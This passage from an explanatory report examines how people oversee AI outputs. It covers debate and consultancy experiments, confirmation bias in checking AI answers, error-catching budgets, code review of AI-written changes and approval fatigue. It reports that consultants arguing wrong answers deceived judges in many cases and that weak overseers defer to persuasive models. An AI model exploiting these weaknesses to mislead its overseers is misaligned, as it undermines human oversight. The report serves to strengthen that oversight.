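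Researchers have proposed other protocols in response, including prover-estimator debate in 2025. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes it as an attempt to reduce the risk of arguments that are persuasive but hard to evaluate.

### Debate against a single adviser

Early experiments with human judges were encouraging. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) had people judge answers to questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Judges were right 84% of the time with human debaters, compared with 74% when a single human consultant argued for one answer. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds and consultancies four, but if both debaters spoke in every round, judges read more speeches in a debate (5.4 versus four).

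When AI filled these roles, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with a consultant. The AI debaters of 2023 quoted much less of the story than people did and often repeated quotations. In 2024, Khan and colleagues did find an advantage for debate between language models, again when the judge couldn't see the source text. They also found that judges agreed more with more capable consultants, which made the judges less accurate.

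In both studies, consultants had to defend the wrong answer half of the time. When human consultants did this, they deceived the judge in 40% of cases. But in normal use, an AI system gives the answer it rates most likely to be correct. Researchers call this open consultancy, and it is harder to beat because a judge who always agrees with a usually correct consultant will usually be right.

### Judges who already know the AI's answer

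*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used open consultancy as the baseline in two studies. Each question had two possible answers and was about law, medicine or Lojban, an invented language. The model answered 75% of the questions correctly.

In the first study, 192 people discussed questions with a language model. Half had first read the model's arguments for both answers. This half did better than the others on questions the model got wrong, but the two groups' overall accuracy didn't differ significantly. On average, people were right 71% of the time. They would have done better by always accepting the model's answer.

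In the second study, 106 people each saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, with its reasoning, and researched each question online. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions for what to look up to check each answer. People with the suggestions were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions would help a non-expert. At the suggested 20 minutes per question, the research would take each person 16 hours, and the results were slightly worse than if people had accepted every answer.

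People also became more confident in GPT-4's answers as they researched them, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. For example, someone who confirms one claim in GPT-4's reasoning may become surer of the whole answer, even though another claim is false. Offering some participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer didn't stop them from becoming more confident in wrong answers.

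Ten other people did the research without AI help and averaged 73%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 people in the main study, though two others scored very low. This group is too small to show that seeing the AI's answer did harm, but a company could repeat the comparison with its own overseers.

### One critique instead of a debate

An overseer may not need to read a whole debate. Elasky and colleagues had one model answer a coding or logic problem, a second model (the critic) agree or disagree, and a weaker model act as judge. For three of the five combinations of models, adding the critic to open consultancy raised the judge's hit rate by 7 to 10 percentage points, with little change in false alarms. In those three combinations, the judge reached the same verdict with and without the later rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. If people respond the same way, an overseer could read one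 critique and skip the later rebuttals.

But the judges were models, and people may respond differently. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate as a whole affected people and models differently.

In the two combinations where debate didn't help, the critic was about as good as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also tended to summarise what the critic had written instead of checking it. One judge checked the answer itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. An overseer with sixty changes to review might well do the same. Before paying people to read critiques, a company could test whether the critic spots errors better than the overseers do alone.

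### How many small checks are enough

Zhang and colleagues work out how much a person can conclude from a series of small checks, allowing for the person's own mistakes. Two probabilities describe each check:

- *q* is the highest probability that a false claim passes when the person carries out the check correctly.
- *c* is the lowest probability that the person carries it out correctly.

In the worst case, a false claim passes whenever the person makes a mistake. If the person accepts a claim only after it passes *n* checks, and the AI always supplies the information they need, then

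$$P(\text{accept a false claim}) \le \big[1 - c(1-q)\big]^n, \qquad P(\text{reject a true claim}) \le 1 - c^n.$$

For example, suppose a person carries out 95% of checks correctly, and a false claim passes half of those.

| Number of checks | Chance of accepting a false claim, at most | Chance of rejecting a true claim, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14.5% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 22.6% |
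| 10 | 0.2% | 40.1% |

With five checks, the hit rate is at least 96%, but the false-alarm rate could be as high as 23%. More checks catch more errors but give the person more chances to reject something correct. If the person is tired or rushed, *c* falls and both limits get worse.

A check is also of little use if it seldom exposes a false claim. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an organiser checking a conference schedule for conflicts. Suppose the schedule fails one of 20 requirements, such as that the speaker Lee's two sessions don't overlap. If the organiser picks a requirement at random each time, 19 out of 20 checks will pass on average. Even an organiser who never makes a mistake would need 59 random checks to reduce the chance of accepting the schedule to 5%. Going through all 20 requirements once would be quicker and would certainly find the conflict. If the schedule failed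 five requirements, 11 random checks would be enough to reduce the chance to 5%.

Some answers take much less work to check than to produce. Multiplying two 100-by-100 matrices (tables of numbers) in the ordinary way takes a million multiplications. Freivalds' test checks a proposed answer with about 30,000 multiplications. It multiplies the original matrices and the proposed answer by a random column of zeros and ones, then compares the results. A wrong answer passes the test at most half the time.

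Zhang and colleagues compare five such tests with one full multiplication, using the same total effort. They wanted to accept at most 5% of wrong answers and reject at most 10% of right ones. The five tests met both targets, with error rates of at most 3.3% and 8.9%. With the full multiplication, the person could accept up to 6.2% of wrong answers, because they might make a mistake in the long calculation. These figures depend on assumptions about how demanding each task is. When the researchers assumed that the full multiplication was easier, it also met both targets.

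No people took part, so a company would have to measure *c* with its own overseers. It would also need a check with a known *q*, and most written justifications don't have one. For example, if a model claims that an applicant's finances are "stable", nobody knows how likely that claim would be to survive one follow-up question if it were false.

### Reading the theorem instead of the proof

A proof checker is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras used one called Lean to formalise a main theorem from their work on debate. A person can leave a 10,000-line proof to the checker and read only the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses.

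The person still has to decide whether the statement expresses what they wanted to know. Zhang and colleagues warn that a formal theorem may not match the original claim. Suppose an engineer asks an AI agent for a program that sorts lists, and the agent proves this:

> For every list, the program's output is in increasing order.

A program that always returned an empty list would satisfy the statement that its output is sorted. An engineer checking a sorting program therefore also needs a proof that the output contains the same items as the input, and has to read the definition of "the same items". If that definition ignores repetition, a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 and still pass.

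The effort of reading therefore depends on the statement and its definitions, however long the proof is. A one-line statement may rely on a dozen unfamiliar definitions, each of which relies on others. In the experiments with rules about aliens, new concepts slowed people down more than extra lines did.

The engineer must also check what the theorem assumes. The trace from the earlier example proposed a binary search after adding an item to the end of a sorted list. An agent could prove that binary search finds any item in a sorted list, and the checker would rightly accept the proof. The engineer would still have to notice that the list may no longer be sorted.

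## Setting a budget for human review

A company with more AI outputs than its staff can check has to decide how long they should spend on each one. If a share *q* of outputs is wrong and there is always another output waiting, an overseer catches on average

$$\frac{60\,q\,h(e)}{c(e)}$$

errors per hour, where *h(e)* is the hit rate and *c(e)* is the number of minutes per output. With *B* minutes for *N* outputs, the total is

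$$q\,h(e)\,\min\!\left(N, \frac{B}{c(e)}\right),$$

because nobody can catch more errors by reading faster than the outputs arrive.

### Summaries or traces

In an invented example, a team has 480 minutes to check 200 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. It can spend two minutes per output reading a summary and catch 45% of the errors in the outputs it checks, or spend six minutes per output reading a trace and catch 55%.

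| | Summary | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught per hour | 1.35 | 0.55 |
| Outputs checked in 480 minutes | 200 | 80 |
| Errors caught in 480 minutes | 9 | 4.4 |
| Outputs checked in 1,200 minutes | 200 | 200 |
| Errors caught in 1,200 minutes | 9 | 11 |

With 480 minutes of review time, the trace does worse than the alternative because reviewers leave 120 outputs unchecked, about 12 of them wrong. The trace does better with 1,200 minutes, and the two perform equally well at about 980 minutes.

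The team shouldn't choose an explanation by errors caught per hour alone, because the summary has the higher rate at every budget, even when reading the traces would catch more errors. Once there is time to read every summary, the team should compare the extra minutes the traces take with the extra errors they catch. Reading all 200 traces takes 800 minutes more than reading all the summaries and catches two more errors, which is nearly seven hours per extra error. That may be worth the time if a missed error could kill someone, but not if it would only annoy a customer.

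The team also catches fewer errors per hour as the AI improves. If only 1% of outputs were wrong, the team would need over seven hours to catch one error, even with the summaries.

### False alarms and serious errors

Suppose the team also rejects 10% of right outputs when it reads summaries and 5% when it reads traces. If catching an error saves *L* and a needless rejection costs *F*, checking *n* outputs is worth

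$$n\,\big[q\,h\,L - (1-q)\,f\,F\big],$$

before paying the reviewers. Let *L* be £100 and *F* be £20. In 480 minutes, the summaries save £900 and waste £360 on 18 needless rejections, for a net gain of £540. The traces gain £368. But if a needless rejection costs £50, the summaries gain nothing and the traces still gain £260. The traces are the better choice once a needless rejection costs more than about £32, although they catch only half as many errors.

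A simple count also treats every error as equally bad. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces both the likelihood and the severity of harm. Two of the 20 wrong outputs might be serious, causing £5,000 of harm each, and the other 18 minor, causing £50 each. The summary and the trace might each reveal half of the minor errors, while only the trace reveals the serious ones. This fits the original hit rates of 45% for summaries and 55% for traces. In 480 minutes, reviewing with summaries would then prevent £450 of harm, and reviewing with traces would prevent £4,180 on average.

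### Rejecting more or seeing more

A higher hit rate can come from greater sensitivity or just from a bias towards rejecting. The standard version of signal detection theory assumes that each output gives the reader some impression of how suspicious it is. Impressions of right outputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, and impressions of wrong ones follow an equally wide curve centred on the reader's sensitivity, *d'*. The reader rejects an output when the impression exceeds a threshold *t*, which represents their bias, so

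$$h = \Phi(d' - t), \qquad f = \Phi(-t),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a point. Lowering the threshold raises both hits and false alarms but leaves *d'* where it was.

| | Hits | False alarms | *d'* | *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 45% | 10% | 1.16 | 1.28 |
| Summary, with readers told to reject when in doubt | 55% | 15% | 1.16 | 1.03 |
| Trace, if it only makes readers more suspicious | 55% | 15% | 1.16 | 1.04 |
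| Trace, if it helps them see more | 55% | 5% | 1.77 | 1.64 |

If the third row described the trace, the team could get the same 11 hits from the summaries by changing one instruction. That would take 400 minutes instead of 1,200. The extra reading is worth considering only if the trace raises *d'*, and the team must count false alarms to find that out.

The best threshold depends on costs and on how common errors are:

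$$t^* = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{(1-q)F}{qL}.$$

With *L* at £100 and *F* at £20, readers of the summaries should reject slightly more outputs than they do now. They would then catch 53% of errors, with a false-alarm rate of 14%. If only 1% of outputs were wrong, they should reject almost nothing and would catch about 2% of errors. At that error rate, review with these summaries is hardly worth doing, and the team needs either an explanation with a much higher *d'* or a way to pick out the risky outputs.

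### Smaller changes and slower reading

Researchers who study code review have traditionally measured the share of defects that reviewers find and the number they find per hour. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019), in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, had 50 people, nearly all professional developers, review one small code change and two large ones. The small change showed 31 lines of new code, and the large ones showed 233 and 490. The researchers had added defects to all three.

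Reviewers found 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% in the large ones. They also found more defects per hour in the small change, 15.7 compared with 9.5. Differences in the defects could explain some of this, so the researchers compared one type, two arguments in the wrong order, that appeared in both the small change and one of the large ones. Reviewers caught it 76% of the time in the small change and 32% to 40% in the large one.

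The cause is less clear. If larger changes overload working memory, they should have been especially hard for reviewers with less working memory capacity, but Baum and colleagues found no significant sign of this. Reviewers may have put in less effort than the large changes needed. They spent 30 minutes on the first large change and 21 on the second, and found fewer defects in the second.

Reviewers with higher working memory capacity found somewhat more of the defects that can be found only by combining several parts of the code, like the binary search on a list that is no longer sorted (a rank correlation of 0.24). Capacity made almost no difference to other defects. Time spent was the strongest predictor of defects found, and reviewers who spent ten more minutes found about 0.7 more defects.

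The experiment also tested whether reviewers work faster when related parts of a change appear together. In one comparison, reviewers found a median of 8.7 defects per hour with a good order and 5.5 with a bad one. That comparison had only 18 participants, and the difference could be chance.

The share of defects found and the number found per hour can favour different reviewers. Sixteen of the people who started the experiment worked for one company and took part in a quiet room, while the rest took part online. The company's developers found 43% of defects at 8.8 per hour, and the online group found 36% at 10.4 per hour. A manager with a long queue might prefer the faster group, while one who must check a few critical changes would want the group that found more of the defects. But neither measure counts false alarms, and reviewers were told to add a remark even when they weren't sure,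 so the results can't show whether a reviewer who found more defects was better at recognising them or just flagged more things.

Reading speed has a similar effect to size. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analysed two sets of programs, totalling 617, whose developers had reviewed their own work. Developers tended to find a smaller share of defects when they reviewed faster, even after the researchers accounted for ability. At 200 lines an hour or less, developers found more than half of the defects in their code.

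A well-known study at Cisco produced looser limits. An article on CM Crossroads lists them as 200 lines per review (400 at most), a speed of no more than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and sessions of less than an hour. Jason Cohen, whose company sold the review tool that Cisco's developers used, told Dr. Dobb's that the study covered 2,500 reviews by 50 developers over ten months. The study measured how many defects reviewers found per line, not what share of known defects they found, so some of the large changes may have had fewer defects per line to find.

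The engineer's six minutes per change is enough to review 20 lines at 200 lines an hour, or 50 lines at 500 lines an hour.

### Reviewing code that AI writes

AI-written changes are often longer than that. At the company He and colleagues studied, the median AI-written change had 66 lines, compared with 41 for other changes. Reviewing sixty changes of 66 lines would take almost 20 hours at Kemerer and Paulk's speed and about eight at Cisco's fastest.

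The company's reviewers didn't have that time either. The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Each reviewer seems to have had a fixed amount of time for careful review and to have given the extra changes whatever time was left.

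Two other studies find that AI-assisted code gets less human review than other code, but AI itself may not be the reason. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, nobody else reviewed or commented on 79% of the merged changes that people made with AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers at least 54,000 merged changes per quarter, reports that people reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for changes with traces of AI. But the gap disappeared when the study gave each contributor equal weight, so a few prolific contributors must account for much of it. He and colleagues likewise find that changes by the same author in the same month were about equally likely to get a human review whether or not AI had written them.

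The two better-controlled comparisons therefore suggest that reviewers neglect AI-written code mainly because there is so much of it. If so, requiring people to review every AI-written change would probably produce more silent approvals unless the company also found more reviewer time. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance which changes can go through without human review.

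None of these studies used planted errors, so they can't measure the share of errors that reviewers catch. Reverted changes reveal only the bugs that someone noticed later, so the figures leave out any that remain unnoticed.

### Sending the right outputs to people

So far the team has chosen outputs at random. It could catch more errors in the same time if it knew which outputs were likely to be wrong. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a method called READY for working out how much human review an AI agent needs to reach a chosen level of reliability. They tested it on 16 agents and 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan.

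Each agent gave an answer and stated its confidence. READY accepts answers above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a person. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

$$R = (1-r)\,a + r\,a_h,$$

where *r* is the share of answers that people review, *a* is the share of accepted answers that are right, and $a_h$ is the share of reviewed answers that end up right. The researchers chose each agent's threshold on half of the cases. They then tested it on the other half, and an agent passed only if they could be 95% confident that *R* was at least 76%.

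| | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Chance of being more confident in a right answer than a wrong one | 60% | 68% |
| Answers that people must review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest $a_h$ at which the agent still passes | 80.5% | 67.7% |

The two agents were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review because its confidence predicted its mistakes less well. For 200 outputs, at six minutes per review, GPT-5.4 would need about 470 minutes of review and the other agent about 355.

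Comparing agents by how much review they need at a single reliability target can mislead, because some agents use only a few confidence values. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five, and no threshold short of reviewing every answer met the target. Qwen 3.7 Plus needed review of 61.9% of its answers and MiniMax M3 only 33.9%, although they were equally accurate and Qwen's confidence was the better guide to which answers were correct. Qwen needed more review because the nearest threshold it could use gave far more reliability than the target required. The comparison of Sonnet 5 with GPT-5.4 doesn't have this problem, because Sonnet 5 reached higher reliability with less review.

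A more serious limitation is that Chatrath and colleagues assumed $a_h$ was 90% for every agent instead of having people review answers. The answers that reach a person are the ones the agent found difficult, and the person may find them difficult too. If half of those answers were wrong, a reviewer with the trace's invented rates of 55% and 5%, who fixed every error they caught, would leave only 75% of the answers right. With $a_h$ at 75%, Sonnet 5 would still pass but GPT-5.4 wouldn't.

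The basic cost formula in READY also uses the same cost for each review, though the method can use separate costs where a company has them. A better explanation could raise $a_h$, and a longer one could raise the cost of each review.

READY can also limit the chance of a severe error, which matters if an agent is confidently wrong about something serious. A company would still have to check some high-confidence answers to find out how often such errors happen.

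### Approving an agent's actions

The time per review is harder to estimate when an agent asks permission mid-task. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the person approving a request has to keep track of the agent's goal, its plan, what it has already done and what the next action could lead to. They describe "approval fatigue", in which people facing repeated requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

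If an agent makes 120 requests in a day and each takes ten seconds to read, reading them takes 20 minutes. If the overseer also needs two minutes each time to recall what the agent was doing, that adds four hours. An overseer with only 20 minutes will have to approve most requests without that context, so a company should time the whole interruption, not just the reading.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses at important points, training people to recognise fatigue, and rotating overseers. Their paper reviews other research and has no data on whether these measures raise the hit rate. Rotation also adds work, because each new overseer has to learn what the agent has been doing.

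In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) propose a budget that shrinks when the overseer is busy. Their example is a submarine crew member who monitors security alerts while also tracking nearby ships. The system would estimate the crew member's workload from data the submarine already records, such as its depth and the number of ships nearby. It would then handle an alert automatically, show the crew member only the riskiest step of the reasoning, ask for a full audit, or, if there was a connection, pass the alert to experts on shore. The researchers suggest judging the system partly by its catch rate per unit of the overseer's capacity, which is close to errors caught per hour. They haven't tested the design, and they acknowledge that handling more alerts automatically could teach people to approve the remaining ones without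 thinking. To counter this, they would require crew members to review a sample of alerts regularly.

Showing one step saves time only if the system can find the right step. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to trace where the error began in 95 failed agent runs. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, long before anything visibly went wrong. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in most of those runs no agent acted on the contradiction.

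An overseer who reads only the end of a long trace would often miss where the error began. If the steps were all about the same length, about half of such errors would begin in the first 1,800 words of a 10,000-word trace, which an average reader would finish in under eight minutes. But the overseer might not recognise the mistake without the evidence that contradicts it, which can come much later. If a program could reliably find both passages, reading them side by side would be a better use of those minutes. Because Wang and colleagues examined only failed runs, their results don't show how often such a program would raise a false alarm.

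### What a study should report

Most published experiments leave out at least one of the numbers in these calculations, and many are too small to estimate them reliably. A study needs about 390 independent judgements of wrong outputs for each explanation to distinguish a hit rate of 45% from one of 55% by the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference). The 20 wrong outputs in the invented example would be far too few if one person judged each.

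A study of comprehension cost should report:

- who the readers were, what they had to decide, how the explanation appeared on screen and how many people the researchers excluded
- how long people spent on each output, including any checking outside the explanation, and how much this varied
- ratings of mental effort, together with scores on a test that people can't pass without reading the explanation
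- the number of wrong outputs that people caught and the number of right ones that they rejected, so that others can calculate *d'* and the threshold
- the share of outputs that were wrong, with separate results for serious errors
- the same measurements for people who saw the output without the explanation
- how many outputs each person reviewed, under what time limit, and whether their times and hit rates changed as they went on
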